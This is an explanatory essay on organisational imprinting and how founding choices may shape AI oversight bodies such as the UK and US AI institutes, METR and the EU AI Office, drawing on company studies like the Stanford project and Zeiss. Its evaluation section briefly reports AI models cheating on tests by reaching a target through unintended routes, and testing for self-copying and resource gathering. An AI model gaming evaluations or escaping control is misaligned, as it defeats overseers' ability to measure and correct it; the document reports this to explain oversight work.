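# How founding conditions shape the long-run behaviour of AI oversight bodies

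## What is organisational imprinting, and which AI oversight bodies can be studied?

Organisational imprinting is the process by which an organisation takes on features of its surroundings in a short formative period, usually its founding, and keeps them after the surroundings have changed. The idea comes from sociology and management research, where scholars have used it mostly to explain companies. It might also apply to AI oversight bodies, a new kind of organisation that has appeared since 2022. These are public or private organisations that test advanced AI systems or supervise the companies that make them. Britain and the United States each founded a government institute for this purpose in November 2023, and a few other bodies date from around the same time.

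The founders of these bodies had to decide quickly what each body was for, whom to hire, what to publish and how closely to work with the AI companies. If imprinting holds here, some of those hurried choices will still shape how the bodies behave in ten or twenty years, under ministers and presidents who had no part in making them. Otherwise, the early choices will matter much less than who is in charge at the time.

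In their 2013 review of the research, the organisation theorists Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave the now standard three-part definition of imprinting. An organisation goes through a brief sensitive period when it is unusually open to outside influence. During that period, it develops features that reflect prominent features of its surroundings. Those features, called imprints, persist even when the surroundings later change a good deal.

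Most of the difficulty lies in the third part. A bakery might open at five in the morning because its first customers worked at the docks. While the docks are busy, the early hours make business sense. If the docks close and twenty years later the bakery still opens at five, the hours start to look like an imprint. If the outside cause has never stopped acting, "continuing pressure" is a better term. Over a few years, the two can look exactly alike.

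### From geese to organisations

The word "imprinting" comes from the study of animals. In the 1930s the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described how newly hatched greylag goslings follow the first large moving thing they meet. Goslings that met Lorenz first kept following him even after they had met other geese. They imprinted in this way only within a day or so of hatching.

The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe made the equivalent argument about organisations in a 1965 essay, *Social Structure and Organizations*, though he didn't use Lorenz's word. Founders can build only with the technology, labour, funding and ideas about running an organisation that are available in their time. Organisations of a given kind tend to appear in a burst, when these resources first make them possible, so they start out alike. Stinchcombe's more surprising claim was that they keep the features they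 started with. In mid-twentieth-century American census figures, he found that the make-up of an industry's workforce still varied with the era in which the industry first arose. Trades older than the factory still relied on unpaid family workers, while the newest industries had far more professionals in their upper ranks.

Why would a feature outlive its reason? Researchers usually point to three forces, and the bakery will do for all of them.

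- **Inertia** is the plain cost of changing. To open at eight, the owner would have to renegotiate the flour delivery and rewrite everybody's shifts. Neither is a disaster, but together they are enough to put the matter off for another year.
- **Habits that become taken for granted** last because nobody weighs the cost at all. New staff learn that the shop opens at five in the same way that they learn where the light switch is, and eventually no one remembers the docks.
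- **People with an interest in the existing order** defend it. The bakers on the early shift draw a night supplement and have their afternoons free, and they will argue against eight o'clock with some energy.

Stinchcombe also allowed that an organisation may keep its old form because that form is still the best one for the job. He noticed, too, that an organisation with no rivals can keep a poor feature for a long time. That seems relevant to government bodies, which do not lose customers to better-run competitors. But a minister can sometimes reorganise a government body by announcement, which is harder to do to a company from outside. So it isn't obvious in advance whether imprints should last longer in public agencies or in firms.

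### Objections to the idea

Imprinting is a popular but rather loose concept. Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016), in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*, argue that it "rests on shaky grounds" and give three reasons drawn from earlier reviews. The research is scattered across many levels of analysis. Most empirical studies relate a condition at founding to an outcome years later but leave out the process that is supposed to connect them. Writers also often use the word to mean little more than that organisations bear some marks of their history.

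Favero and colleagues make a related complaint, taken from the business historians Matthias Kipping and Behlül Üsdiken, that researchers look back from the present to a simplified past and skip everything in between. AI oversight bodies are good to study in this respect because they were founded recently and much of what has happened since is on the public record.

Describing the environment as "stamping" itself on a passive organisation also leaves out the people involved. The usual counter-example is Victoria Johnson's 2007 study of the founding of the Paris Opera. Johnson described a founder who picked elements from the surroundings and combined them, while powerful backers helped or got in the way. On this view, founders partly choose the founding conditions (the legal basis, money, people, mission, rules and outside ties with which a body starts) from the options their surroundings allow.

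What happens to an imprint afterwards is also less simple than "it stays". Favero and colleagues, drawing mainly on a 2015 review by Zeki Simsek and colleagues, list four possible fates:

- The imprint persists, sometimes with a new function.
- It grows stronger, for example because managers keep investing in an early commitment.
- It decays, after a change of management, say, or a run of poor results.
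- It mixes with newer imprints and turns into something else.

The last of these is possible because an organisation can have sensitive periods after its founding. Marquis and Tilcsik tie sensitive periods to transitions, and an organisation may go through several transitions.

This is more realistic than imprinting in geese, but it lets the theory fit any history. A feature that lasts counts as an imprint, one that disappears counts as an imprint that decayed, and one that is replaced counts as a sign of a new sensitive period. Researchers can prevent this only by specifying the period, the feature and its origin in advance, and then checking whether the surroundings changed while the feature stayed the same.

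### Path dependence and cohort effects

Two neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with imprinting.

Path dependence is a process in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely. It can begin at any time. The standard toy model is an urn with one red ball and one white ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. After *n* draws, of which *r* were red, the chance that the next ball is red is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The share of red balls eventually settles at a level nobody could have predicted, and the early draws influence that level most.

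In the urn, a lucky early run makes itself more likely to continue, and the balls have no surroundings to copy. If the bakery's hours were path-dependent, opening at five would bring in taxi drivers and nurses, their custom would make opening at five more profitable, and that would bring in more of them. An imprint needs no such feedback. It stays because nothing has dislodged it, and we should be able to identify what in the surroundings it came from. Path dependence also has no sensitive period, so it can start in an organisation's tenth year as easily as in its first.

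Imprinting can be hard to distinguish from path dependence, because an imprint that grows stronger through repeated investment looks much like path dependence that began at the founding. In practice, researchers can check whether a feature becomes more entrenched with use, which suggests the feedback behind path dependence, or simply persists, which suggests an imprint.

A cohort effect is a difference shared by everything that started at the same time, and researchers can observe it without knowing its cause. All the bakeries that opened in a town in one decade may resemble each other because of how they began, or because the same recession later hit them all. Imprinting is the first of these explanations. It can also make members of one cohort differ, since two organisations founded in the same month may have had quite different surroundings.

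The main AI oversight bodies all date from 2022 to early 2024, so they form a single cohort, and there is no older generation to compare them with. Researchers can only compare bodies within the cohort, such as a British ministry's institute and an American standards agency's, or compare them with older regulators in other fields. The second kind of comparison rests on analogy.

### What an AI evaluation is

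The main work of most of these bodies is the AI evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The aim is to assess and compare how models perform on different tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the US institute. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's measurement agency.)

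Suppose the worry is that a model could help somebody break into computer networks. An evaluation might then go like this:

1. The testers build tasks that stand in for the real thing, such as a practice network with a hidden file that only a successful intruder can read.
2. They give the model a command line and the tools that an attacker would have. They then work on getting the best performance out of it, because a low score can come from a clumsy set-up as easily as from a weak model.
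3. They run each task many times and count the successes.
4. They compare the result with that of earlier models, or of skilled people on the same tasks.

Someone also has to read the logs, because a model that works through many steps on its own may reach the hidden file by a route the testers never intended, and the score then measures the wrong thing. The US institute has published a research post on this kind of cheating.

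Other evaluations test people as well as models. "Uplift" means how much a model adds to what a person could already do, and one way to measure it is to give two groups the same task and let only one use the model. NIST has a draft guide to such studies out for public comment until February 2027. The British AI Security Institute's research areas include some that are harder to score than a break-in, which either succeeds or fails: whether a model's safeguards prevent misuse, whether the model reliably behaves as its makers intend, and whether people could keep control of it if it did not. A model may behave as intended in some situations but not in others, and testers can stage only a limited number of them.

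Governments wanted their own bodies for this work in 2023 because they had very little ability to do it. ChatGPT had gained a mass audience over the previous winter, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in March. The frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, mostly chose and ran the tests on their own models and decided what to publish. There were a few exceptions, such as when OpenAI let a small non-profit team called ARC Evals test early versions of GPT-4, before its release, for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources. But few civil servants could have run such a test, or judged whether somebody else had run it well. The AI Security Institute still justifies its existence in much the same way, saying that governments need to understand advanced AI to keep the public safe.

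Universities or private auditors could have done some of this, but two things favoured a government body. Some of the most worrying subjects, such as biological and chemical weapons, involve information that governments restrict. Testing is also most useful before a model's public release, so the developer has to hand over something secret. Testing by an outside body at that stage is called pre-deployment evaluation. In 2023, neither Britain nor the United States legally required developers to allow it, so the institutes relied on voluntary access agreements, in which developers agree to let an outside body test their models.

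### The bodies and their names

Five bodies have enough of a record to be worth following.

| Body | Founding date | Parent or origin | Changes of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; grew out of a government taskforce of spring 2023 | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute from February 2025 |
| US institute | November 2023 | NIST, part of the Department of Commerce | US AI Safety Institute; CAISI from June 2025; CAISSI from about the start of October 2026 |
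| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | None |
| METR | 2022 | A team inside the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit | ARC Evals; METR from December 2023 |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Independent research group in London | None |

These bodies differ in legal status and powers. The EU AI Office supervises developers under the AI Act, while METR and Apollo Research are private groups with no public powers. The UK institute calls itself a research organisation inside government, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

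Some of these bodies began work before their official founding dates. The British taskforce was hiring people and talking to companies months before the institute existed, and METR had been working for more than a year before it took its present name. If the sensitive period is when habits form, it began before the official launch in both cases.

The US institute raises the opposite question of whether it has been founded more than once. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST describes the body as "re-established", which suggests a fresh start. But ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice from an American advocacy group, reports that it was still housed at NIST after the change. Whether June 2025 was a second sensitive period or only a change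 of name depends on what happened to the body's work.

The later renaming followed a change in official terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the new official term is "Super Intelligence", or "SI", and that federal agencies are to use it in their communications. NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017 and was last edited on 30 September, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). By 12 October Reuters had used the institute's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

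So the name almost certainly changed between 29 September and 12 October 2026. An earlier date in that range is more likely if NIST treated the institute's name as it treated its own web page, but that is an inference. This renaming also seems different in kind from the one in 2025, because it resulted from a change of vocabulary across the federal government.

### What there is to follow

Four founding choices are worth tracking through all this:

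- **Mission:** what the founders said the body was for.
- **Staffing:** whom they hired first, and from where.
- **Publication habits:** what the body made public about its tests, and how soon.
- **Ties to AI companies:** on what terms developers let the body in.

Founders had to decide each of them early, and each leaves evidence that outsiders can check later, such as job histories, published test results and agreements with developers.

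The AI bodies are about three years old, and METR, the oldest, is about four. That is very little time to test a theory about what lasts, but some testing is possible because the bodies' surroundings have already changed. Britain got a new government in July 2024 and the United States a new president in January 2025, so both countries' institutes have worked under leaders who did not create them. A founding feature that disappeared within two years of such a change is decent evidence against a lasting imprint. A feature that has lasted three years is much weaker evidence for one, because inertia alone could preserve most features that long, and in several cases the original outside cause is still at work. Evidence about longer periods has to come from older agencies, and how well it applies to AI bodies is a matter of judgement.

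## How do researchers show that founding choices last?

Most of the evidence on imprinting comes from companies, because there are many of them, they start in different ways, and they fail often enough for researchers to see which starts went badly. The best-known study is the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began in 1994 and followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley. Other researchers have traced founding choices over much longer periods, in the company boards of American cities and in the German optics firm Zeiss. In each case, researchers can see that an early feature is still there later, but it is hard to rule out other reasons for the match.

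### The Stanford study of young firms

For the first round of the project, described in *The Road Taken* (1996), Baron, Burton and Hannan searched commercial databases and found 676 technology firms in the Valley that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. The firms worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, or medical and biological technology. The researchers left out foreign-owned firms and divisions of larger companies, because their habits might come from a head office elsewhere. They approached 250 firms, and 100 agreed to take part. Later rounds added several dozen more.

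The firms were all in one region and one broad industry, so their surroundings were roughly the same. Differences between them were therefore more likely to come from the founders than from, say, the local job market.

Interviewers asked each founder whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. About two-thirds of the founders could describe some kind of plan for managing people. One founder's plan was simply "you work, you get paid". Another founder thought models were "a source of failure for start-ups" and that a company should become successful before acquiring one.

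The researchers then sorted the answers by what would keep staff at the firm, whom the founder wanted to hire and how the founder meant to control the work. That gives 36 possible combinations, but most founders fell into a handful of them. In Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, the handful had become five employment models:

| Model | What keeps staff | Whom to hire | How to control the work |
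|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with skills for the task | Pressure from colleagues |
| Commitment | A family-like bond with the firm | People who fit the culture | Pressure from colleagues |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work or chances to develop | People qualified for a set role | Formal procedures |
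| Autocracy | Money | People with skills for the task | Direct oversight by the boss |

Engineering was the most common model, and it resembles the popular picture of a Silicon Valley start-up. Only 6.6% of the firms were bureaucracies, with the sort of formal personnel management that ordinary companies have, according to the Benton Institute's *Yes, Silicon Valley, Sometimes You Need More Bureaucracy*.

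The researchers built the categories after reading the transcripts (the 1996 paper had four models, not five), so they did not predict which types they would find. When a founder's answer was unclear, they recorded the engineering option by default, so the engineering group includes some founders who had only been vague.

Among the first 100 firms, the founder's model helped to explain which personnel policies a firm later adopted, when it adopted them, and how soon it appointed a full-time personnel manager. Baron, Hannan and Burton (1999) found in *Building the iron cage* that firms whose founders had wanted a bureaucracy ended up with more managerial and administrative jobs than otherwise similar firms. The gap was largest with firms that had started on the commitment model. The early mix of men and women on the staff also made a difference.

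Founders who wanted a bureaucracy got one. Firms of the same size in the same business could plausibly have ended up with similar numbers of managers, whatever their founders had said, because the work required it. Growth did push firms towards more administration, but it did not erase their initial differences.

The founders' models were also related to the odds of a stock-market listing, the main financial goal for most of these firms. Firms that began with the commitment model had the best odds. *Commitment Counts*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article written when the project was tracking 167 firms, presented the result to managers as practical advice.

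### What happened to firms that changed their model

The interviewers had asked about both the founder's model and the current one, so the researchers could identify firms that had switched. If the founding model were only a set of preferences on paper, replacing it should have done the firm little harm.

Baron and colleagues checked this using data on yearly staff turnover at more than 100 firms between 1991 and 1995. Turnover rose in firms that changed their model, and the extra departures seem to have come mostly from the most senior employees. The researchers called this "old guard disenchantment". People who had joined one kind of company were now working in another, and in Silicon Valley in the 1990s they could easily get a job elsewhere. Higher turnover in turn slowed revenue growth.

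Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, followed the firms until June 2001. Of 177 independent companies, 154 had complete enough records for a study of failure, 156 for a study of stock-market listings, and 42 for a study of market value after listing. Changing the employment model raised the hazard rate, the chance that a firm still operating at a given age would fail at that age. It also slowed growth in market value among listed firms. *When (Organizational) Change Hurts*, a summary for managers by Hsu, Baron and colleagues, reports that a firm that altered its founder's model was three times as likely to fail as one that kept it.

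Hannan and colleagues also looked at firms that had replaced a founding chief executive with an outsider. The new chief executive slowed the growth in market value but had no appreciable effect on whether the firm failed. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) concluded that the important thing was whether the original model survived the change of leader. If something similar holds for an AI oversight body, replacing its director would matter less than changing what kind of workplace it is.

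Abandoning a founder's plan may not itself cause firms to fail, because a firm that is running out of money is more likely to do both. The researchers looked only at failures that came after a firm had entered the study, which removes the simplest form of this problem, but a firm can be in trouble for years before it closes. The result for outside chief executives helps a little, because struggling firms also replace their founders, and those replacements didn't raise the failure rate much. But successful firms also hire outsiders when they prepare for a listing, so the comparison is imperfect.

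The engineering default adds some noise. If a founder gave a vague answer and a later chief executive gave a clear one, the firm could appear to have changed its model when it had not. Such errors would normally hide a real effect rather than create a false one. Hannan and colleagues also predicted that changing the model would make a firm less likely to list, but in their summary of the results they claim support only for their predictions on failure and market value.

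Baron and colleagues acknowledged the limits of the interviews, which asked people to remember intentions up to ten years old. A founder whose company now has a thick staff handbook may wrongly remember always having wanted one, and that error alone would create an apparent link between the founding model and the present company. Employees might also have described the company quite differently.

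Even if we take the results at face value, they mostly show that changing a founding model hurts a firm. That is a good reason to expect founding models to last, but it doesn't show that they outlast the conditions that produced them. The typical firm was only about six years old when interviewers first visited, and many still had a founder in charge. In those firms, the founder's continued control can explain why the company resembled the founder's plans, without any theory of imprinting.

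The finding on senior staff also complicates predictions about an organisation's future. These staff are the most attached to the founding model. When they leave in protest, the organisation suffers, but it also loses the model's best defenders, so a change that survives the first bad year or two may be hard to undo.

### Does the feature outlive its cause?

The best way to tell an imprint from continuing pressure is to find a case where the original cause has gone and see whether the feature stays. There are four possibilities:

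| | The feature is still there | The feature has gone |
|---|---|---|
| **The cause has stopped** | Evidence for an imprint | Evidence against an imprint |
| **The cause is still acting** | Imprint or continuing pressure; no way to tell | Evidence against an imprint |

Many claims of imprinting rest on cases where the founding conditions have not changed. Suppose an AI institute relied on voluntary access agreements in 2023 and still relies on them three years later. If it has no legal power to demand access, this is very weak evidence of imprinting. A real test would come after the legislature gave it that power. If the institute still relied on voluntary agreements, its founding choices might explain why.

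Marquis's 2003 study of company boards, *The Pressure of the Past*, is a good example of the top-left box. Two companies have a tie if the same person sits on both their boards. Before air travel, it was hard to attend regular board meetings in a distant city, so companies mostly shared directors with their neighbours. Air travel removed that constraint for everyone. But Marquis found that, decades later, companies in cities whose business communities had formed before air travel still had more local board ties than companies in cities that had grown up since. Newer companies in the older cities tended to follow the local pattern, even though they were founded after air travel began.

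One strength of this design is that the cause is specific and we know roughly when it stopped. Another is that Marquis didn't need to follow any company from birth, because old and new cities now have the same travel conditions and can be compared directly. The weakness is that older American cities differ from newer ones in many other ways. For instance, they have older families and older private clubs, and an active club continues to encourage local ties. The club could also be called an imprint, but it would then be an imprint on the city rather than on the companies.

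### How Ernst Abbe's methods became fixed at Zeiss

Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, studied a single company, Zeiss, in much more depth, using several hundred documents from its archives. Carl Zeiss opened a workshop in the German town of Jena in 1846 and made microscopes. Lens makers worked by trial and error. Zeiss disliked this and wanted to calculate a lens before making it, but nobody yet knew how. The physicist Ernst Abbe joined the firm in 1866 and had worked out the necessary theory by 1872.

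Abbe arrived twenty years after the founding, so this is not quite an example of a founding choice. Becker treats the move from craft to science as another sensitive period. That seems fair, because the firm was still small and was changing how it did nearly everything. It had fewer than 40 employees in 1872 and more than 350 by 1889.

Becker describes several ways in which Abbe's approach became part of the firm. As the firm grew, Abbe divided work that one craftsman had previously done alone into separate jobs for calculating, drawing and measuring, and later gave them their own offices. Once those offices existed, later managers who needed more capacity tended to add another of the same kind. By 1943 the firm had five calculation offices.

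Abbe also taught people in person. For two years, he questioned one employee, Max Fischer, about his work for two hours a day. He criticised each of Fischer's letters from the recipient's point of view. Abbe abruptly stopped the sessions once he felt sure that Fischer would handle business as Abbe wanted. Other senior people copied Abbe without formal lessons, and combined scientific work with running the company because he had done both.

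Finally, the firm had written rules. In 1891 Abbe transferred ownership of the firm to a new foundation, and he later wrote its 122 paragraphs of statutes. At least one member of the management board had to be an expert in a relevant science. The firm could enter only industries that kept a close link between science and technology, and could not buy stakes in other industries even as an investment. Abbe explained that the statutes were meant largely to make the firm's existing practices permanent.

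The firm had practised Abbe's methods for about two decades before he wrote them down, so the rules described habits people already had. That order probably matters. Staff at an AI institute that writes its procedures in its first few months may find it easier to ignore a rule that has never matched their work.

The Zeiss case is interesting mainly because the firm was split in 1945. American troops reached Jena first, but the town was due to pass to the Soviet zone, so they took 77 of the firm's most important staff west. This left one Zeiss firm in a market economy and another in a planned one. Both set up calculation offices, development offices and measurement units again. Four decades after the split, they were still patenting in much the same areas of technology. Becker cites a correlation of 0.93 between the two firms' patenting, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

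Legal force alone doesn't explain why the eastern firm kept to similar technologies, because East Germany suspended the foundation's rules in 1948, when the state took over the firm. Becker argues that employees felt bound by Abbe's principles even when they had no legal force. In the West the rules remained legally binding, so they were a continuing pressure as well as a trace of the past.

The patent figure has other possible explanations besides imprinting. Anyone who makes high-end optical instruments needs precision and a good deal of physics, whatever Abbe thought. The two firms also started from the same expertise in 1945, and each successful patent makes the next one in the same field easier, which is path dependence. The patent figure is therefore less likely to convince sceptics of imprinting than the way Zeiss organised its research. Between the world wars, many companies set up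 central research departments, while Zeiss left most research with the heads of its product departments. Other firms in similar conditions organised their research differently, so the nature of the business can't fully explain Zeiss's approach. That approach eventually weakened, and the Jena firm set up a central research department in 1946.

Becker chose Zeiss partly because historians already knew that some of its features had lasted. Studying such a case is a sensible way to learn how imprinting works, but not how often it happens. To learn that, we would also need the archives of optics firms whose founders had equally strong views but whose successors dropped them.

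It can be hard to say that a cause has stopped. *How Imprints Transcend Era and Terra* (2026), a study of German companies, links past leaders' support for Hitler and the Nazi Party to the foreign markets the companies enter today. It gives two reasons for the link. The companies remain alert to their own history, and Jewish communities outside them keep the memory alive. The companies' own alertness could well be an imprint, but the communities' memory is an outside influence that never went away, so by the definitions used here it is continuing pressure.

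### The state of the wider research

In *What's Past Is Prologue*, Simsek, Fox and Heavey (2015) reviewed the research on imprinting and concluded that the idea had spread to many fields because it was intuitively appealing, while the theory behind it had become increasingly fragmented. The studies are therefore better read as tests of different claims. Some concern a founder's beliefs and others the economy in the founding year, and they measure very different outcomes.

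Some newer research examines how people keep imprints going rather than whether imprints last. Becker's study is one example. In another, *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) spent time inside a social venture to see how features from its founding carried forward under later layers of imprints. This approach answers the old complaint that researchers skip everything between the founding and the present. But each study covers fewer firms, so it provides less information about how common imprinting is.

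Clean null results are hard to find, perhaps because a study is less interesting to publish if it finds that the founding didn't matter. The closest is *Imprinting through inheritance*, a study of firms and their descendants across two eras with different conditions and values. The conditions of the era strongly affected how entrepreneurial the first generation of firms was, but had no direct influence on later generations, which took after the generation just before them. If this holds more widely, an imprint can last across generations of organisations only as long as each one passes it to the next.

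Hannan and colleagues list thirteen earlier studies of organisations that altered some basic feature. Most, but not all, of the researchers read their results as support for the idea that such change is disruptive. Hannan and colleagues also repeat an older prediction that an organisation's mission is the hardest feature to change, followed by its form of authority, its core technology (including the skills of its staff) and the way it deals with outsiders. For example, a university can replace its textbooks every year, but would find it very hard to switch from the liberal arts to vocational training.

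Researchers can also mistake a good start for an imprint. Marquis separated the two in *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, a study of American banks. A bank that began with plenty of money may grow for decades simply because that money earns more. Marquis argued more narrowly that banks founded in places where they had to learn to coordinate several units would later be more inclined to grow by buying other banks. Similarly, an AI institute that started with a large budget may still do more testing than its peers years later, and the budget alone could explain the difference.

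### Very little of this is about government

Those thirteen studies of change cover newspapers, hospitals, wineries, savings banks, airlines, colleges, car makers, semiconductor firms, radio stations, social movement organisations and bicycle makers. Some of the hospitals and colleges may have been public, but none of the studies is about government agencies as such. The Stanford project and the Zeiss study are about companies.

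Founding effects are harder to study in public agencies than in firms. A researcher can find 676 young technology firms in one valley, but a country usually has one nuclear regulator and one drug regulator. Agencies also differ in their laws, their powers and the industries they watch, so it is hard to say which difference at the founding led to which difference later. They have no share price, and their closure is not equivalent to a firm's failure, because agencies close when politicians decide to close them rather than when they run out of money.

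In *Inertia and Public Bureaucracy*, Naseer and Heine argue that a government agency's initial policy choices come with constraints that alter the choices its officials make later, particularly over budgets. To take an invented example, an agency that decides in its first year to build its own laboratory must later pay for staff and maintenance, which leaves less money for an official who would rather spend it on outside experts. The argument is plausible, but their model is theoretical and uses no data, so it shows how founding choices could bind an agency but not how often they do or for how long.

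Applying imprinting to AI oversight bodies is a large jump from companies to government. Some of the company evidence probably applies better than the rest. The Stanford result on turnover depended on skilled people who could easily leave for another job, which describes the technical staff of an AI institute fairly well. The result on failure depended on competition, and few civil servants worry that changing their organisation would put it out of business.

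### The organisations that are missing

Even a careful study can go wrong if it includes only the organisations that survived. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 100 oversight bodies start with feature A, such as a fixed term for the director. Of the bodies with A, 60% survive for twenty years, compared with only 20% of those without it.

- Of the 50 bodies with A, 30 survive.
- Of the 50 bodies without A, 10 survive.
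- Of the 40 survivors, 30 have A, which is 75%.

Half the founders chose fixed terms, and none of the bodies later changed this. But three-quarters of the surviving bodies have fixed terms, so someone who studies only the survivors could wrongly conclude that most founders favoured fixed terms, or that bodies gradually adopted them.

Studying only surviving organisations can also make founding features look more durable than they are. The Stanford study found that firms that changed their model were more likely to disappear, so a sample of survivors would overrepresent firms that kept theirs. Suppose half of 100 firms change their model and half keep it. If 10% of the keepers and 30% of the changers fail, 45 keepers and 35 changers remain, and 56% of the survivors have their original model, although only 50% of all the firms kept it. If the failure rates are 20% and 60%, 40 keepers and 20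 changers remain, and the share rises to 67%. Changers are three times as likely to fail in both cases, but the distortion grows with the overall failure rate.

Researchers can avoid survivorship bias by listing organisations soon after they are founded and keeping those that later fail in the data. The Stanford researchers did this for firms that had entered their sample, but they could not interview firms that had already failed, a limitation Baron and colleagues acknowledged.

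For AI oversight bodies, the main risk of bias comes from the choice of older regulators to compare them with. The regulators that come to mind first still exist or lasted long enough for somebody to write their history. An agency that lost its founding mission and closed after four years is much less likely to be used as an example.

### Age, date and founding year

Researchers also cannot fully separate the effects of an organisation's founding year, its age and the current year, because the founding year plus the age always equals the current year.

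Suppose we want to explain how much an oversight body publishes. It might publish less as it gets older, because its staff become more cautious. All bodies might publish less from year to year, because governments have become more worried about security. Or bodies from later founding years might have been more secretive from the start. Only the last of these could be an imprint. We could try to write

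publication = *a* × age + *d* × date + *f* × founding year

and estimate *a*, *d* and *f* from the data. But since age + founding year − date is always zero, we can add any number to *a* and *f*, subtract the same number from *d*, and get exactly the same predictions. The data will fit a story in which all the change comes from ageing just as well as one in which ageing does nothing.

Researchers can separate the effects of founding date, age and current events by adding an assumption, such as that ageing has no effect after the tenth year, or by measuring the suspected cause directly. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Marquis, for example, could use the arrival of air travel rather than founding date alone. Sudden changes are also easier to attribute to a cause than steady trends. If every body cuts its publications in the month after a new secrecy law, the law is a better explanation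 than age.

The problem is worse for the British and American institutes because both started in November 2023, so they have always been the same age on the same date. If both publish less in 2026 than in 2024, they may have matured or the times may have changed. A difference between them is more informative. Their governments changed hands about six months apart, so if the British institute's behaviour shifted after July 2024 and the American institute's only after January 2025, neither ageing nor a worldwide trend would be a good explanation.

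### What three years of data can show

How much we can learn from bodies that are only three years old depends on how quickly founding features normally fade. Nobody knows that rate, but we can work through some invented ones.

If 90% of a body's founding features carry over from each year to the next, about 73% remain after three years (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If only 50% carry over, 12.5% remain. We can tell these rates apart even with few bodies. If we track four founding features in each of five bodies, we should expect about fifteen of the twenty to remain after three years at the slower rate of decay, and two or three at the faster one.

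A single feature gives weaker evidence. It is about six times as likely to last three years under slow decay as under fast decay (73% against 12.5%). Seeing it last that long should shift our opinion towards slow decay, but on average one in eight fast-fading features will also last three years.

Three years of data are much less useful for the most important question, whether anything lasts for good. In a third pattern, 60% of founding features are true imprints that never fade, and half of whatever remains of the others disappears each year.

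| Invented pattern | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% carries over each year | 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 50% carries over each year | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | Almost nothing |
| 60% is permanent, the rest halves each year | 80% | 65% | 60% | 60% |

After three years, the top and bottom rows are at 73% and 65%. With twenty features, that is about fifteen surviving versus thirteen, and we could easily get either number by luck. But in the top row nearly everything from the founding eventually disappears, while in the bottom row most of it is still there after twenty years. So a high survival rate today is compatible with either strong imprinting or none in the long run.

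In real data, the features of one body would not be independent. A single budget cut or new minister could remove three of them in a week, so twenty features provide less information than twenty separate tests. The rates are also unlikely to be constant. A feature may last for years because nobody has tried to change it, then disappear the first time someone does. We therefore learn more from a year in which a new government reviews an institute than from several quiet years.

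Longer records let researchers compare whole patterns over time. *Not All Bridging Ties Are Equal* used the history of law firms in Nashville from 1933 to 1978 to study how long a firm benefits from its past links to otherwise separate groups. The benefit might fade quickly, which was the usual view, or accumulate as lawyers learn from their contacts, or depend on the period in which they made those contacts. Forty-five years of records is enough to distinguish these possibilities. For the AI bodies, the top and bottom rows of the table would be easier to tell apart by about 2033, when they would predict seven and twelve surviving features out of twenty, respectively.

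## Does the way a body is created decide how long it survives?

In the main American and British studies, more than half of government agencies closed within a few decades, despite their reputation for permanence. Some lasted only a year or two, while others are still operating after ninety. Political scientists have tried to explain the difference by looking at how each agency began: whether a legislature or a president created it, whether the president can dismiss its head, and whether it belongs to a larger department. Their work is the closest thing to a large study of founding conditions in government. They measure only whether an agency lasts, though, and they disagree about what counts as lasting.

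### Why politicians try to fix an agency's design at birth

When the US Congress creates an agency, it hands decisions to people who mostly answer to the president, who may want something quite different from what Congress voted for. Presidents can reorganise an agency, trim its budget request or replace its head. Congress can limit each of these powers in the founding law, for example by spelling out the agency's duties in detail, giving its head a fixed term, or letting it send its budget request to Congress without White House edits. Researchers call such features "insulation" and building them in at the start "hardwiring".

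*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) discusses the two best-known explanations of why politicians do this, both from 1989.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast treat insulation as a way to make promises believable. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president all prefer a new food-safety law to none. The House suspects that once the law passes, the president will have the agency enforce it far more strictly than they agreed. The president can promise not to, but could easily break that promise later. So the House votes no, and all three lose a law they wanted. If the law itself fixes the agency's procedures, the House can vote for it without relying on the president's promise.

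Terry Moe argues that a coalition in power expects to lose office eventually. Interest groups expect this too, and they give less support in return for a policy they think will last two years than for one they think will last twenty. So the coalition puts the agency beyond the reach of future politicians, and accepts less control over it for its own members too.

McCubbins and his co-authors describe founders who protect themselves from each other, while Moe describes founders who protect themselves from whoever wins the next election. Both groups of founders more or less intend to create an imprint, because they need the design to last after the politics that produced it have changed.

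Lewis raises an obvious objection to both. If the opposing party wins Congress and the White House, it can repeal the fixed terms and special procedures, or abolish the agency altogether. The insulation would then fail against the party it was meant to protect the agency from.

In the United States, a body created by law is protected partly because repealing that law is hard. A repeal has to get through both chambers and past the president, and it usually needs the support of sixty of the hundred senators. This protection is much weaker in a parliamentary system with two main parties, where a new government can normally pass what it likes.

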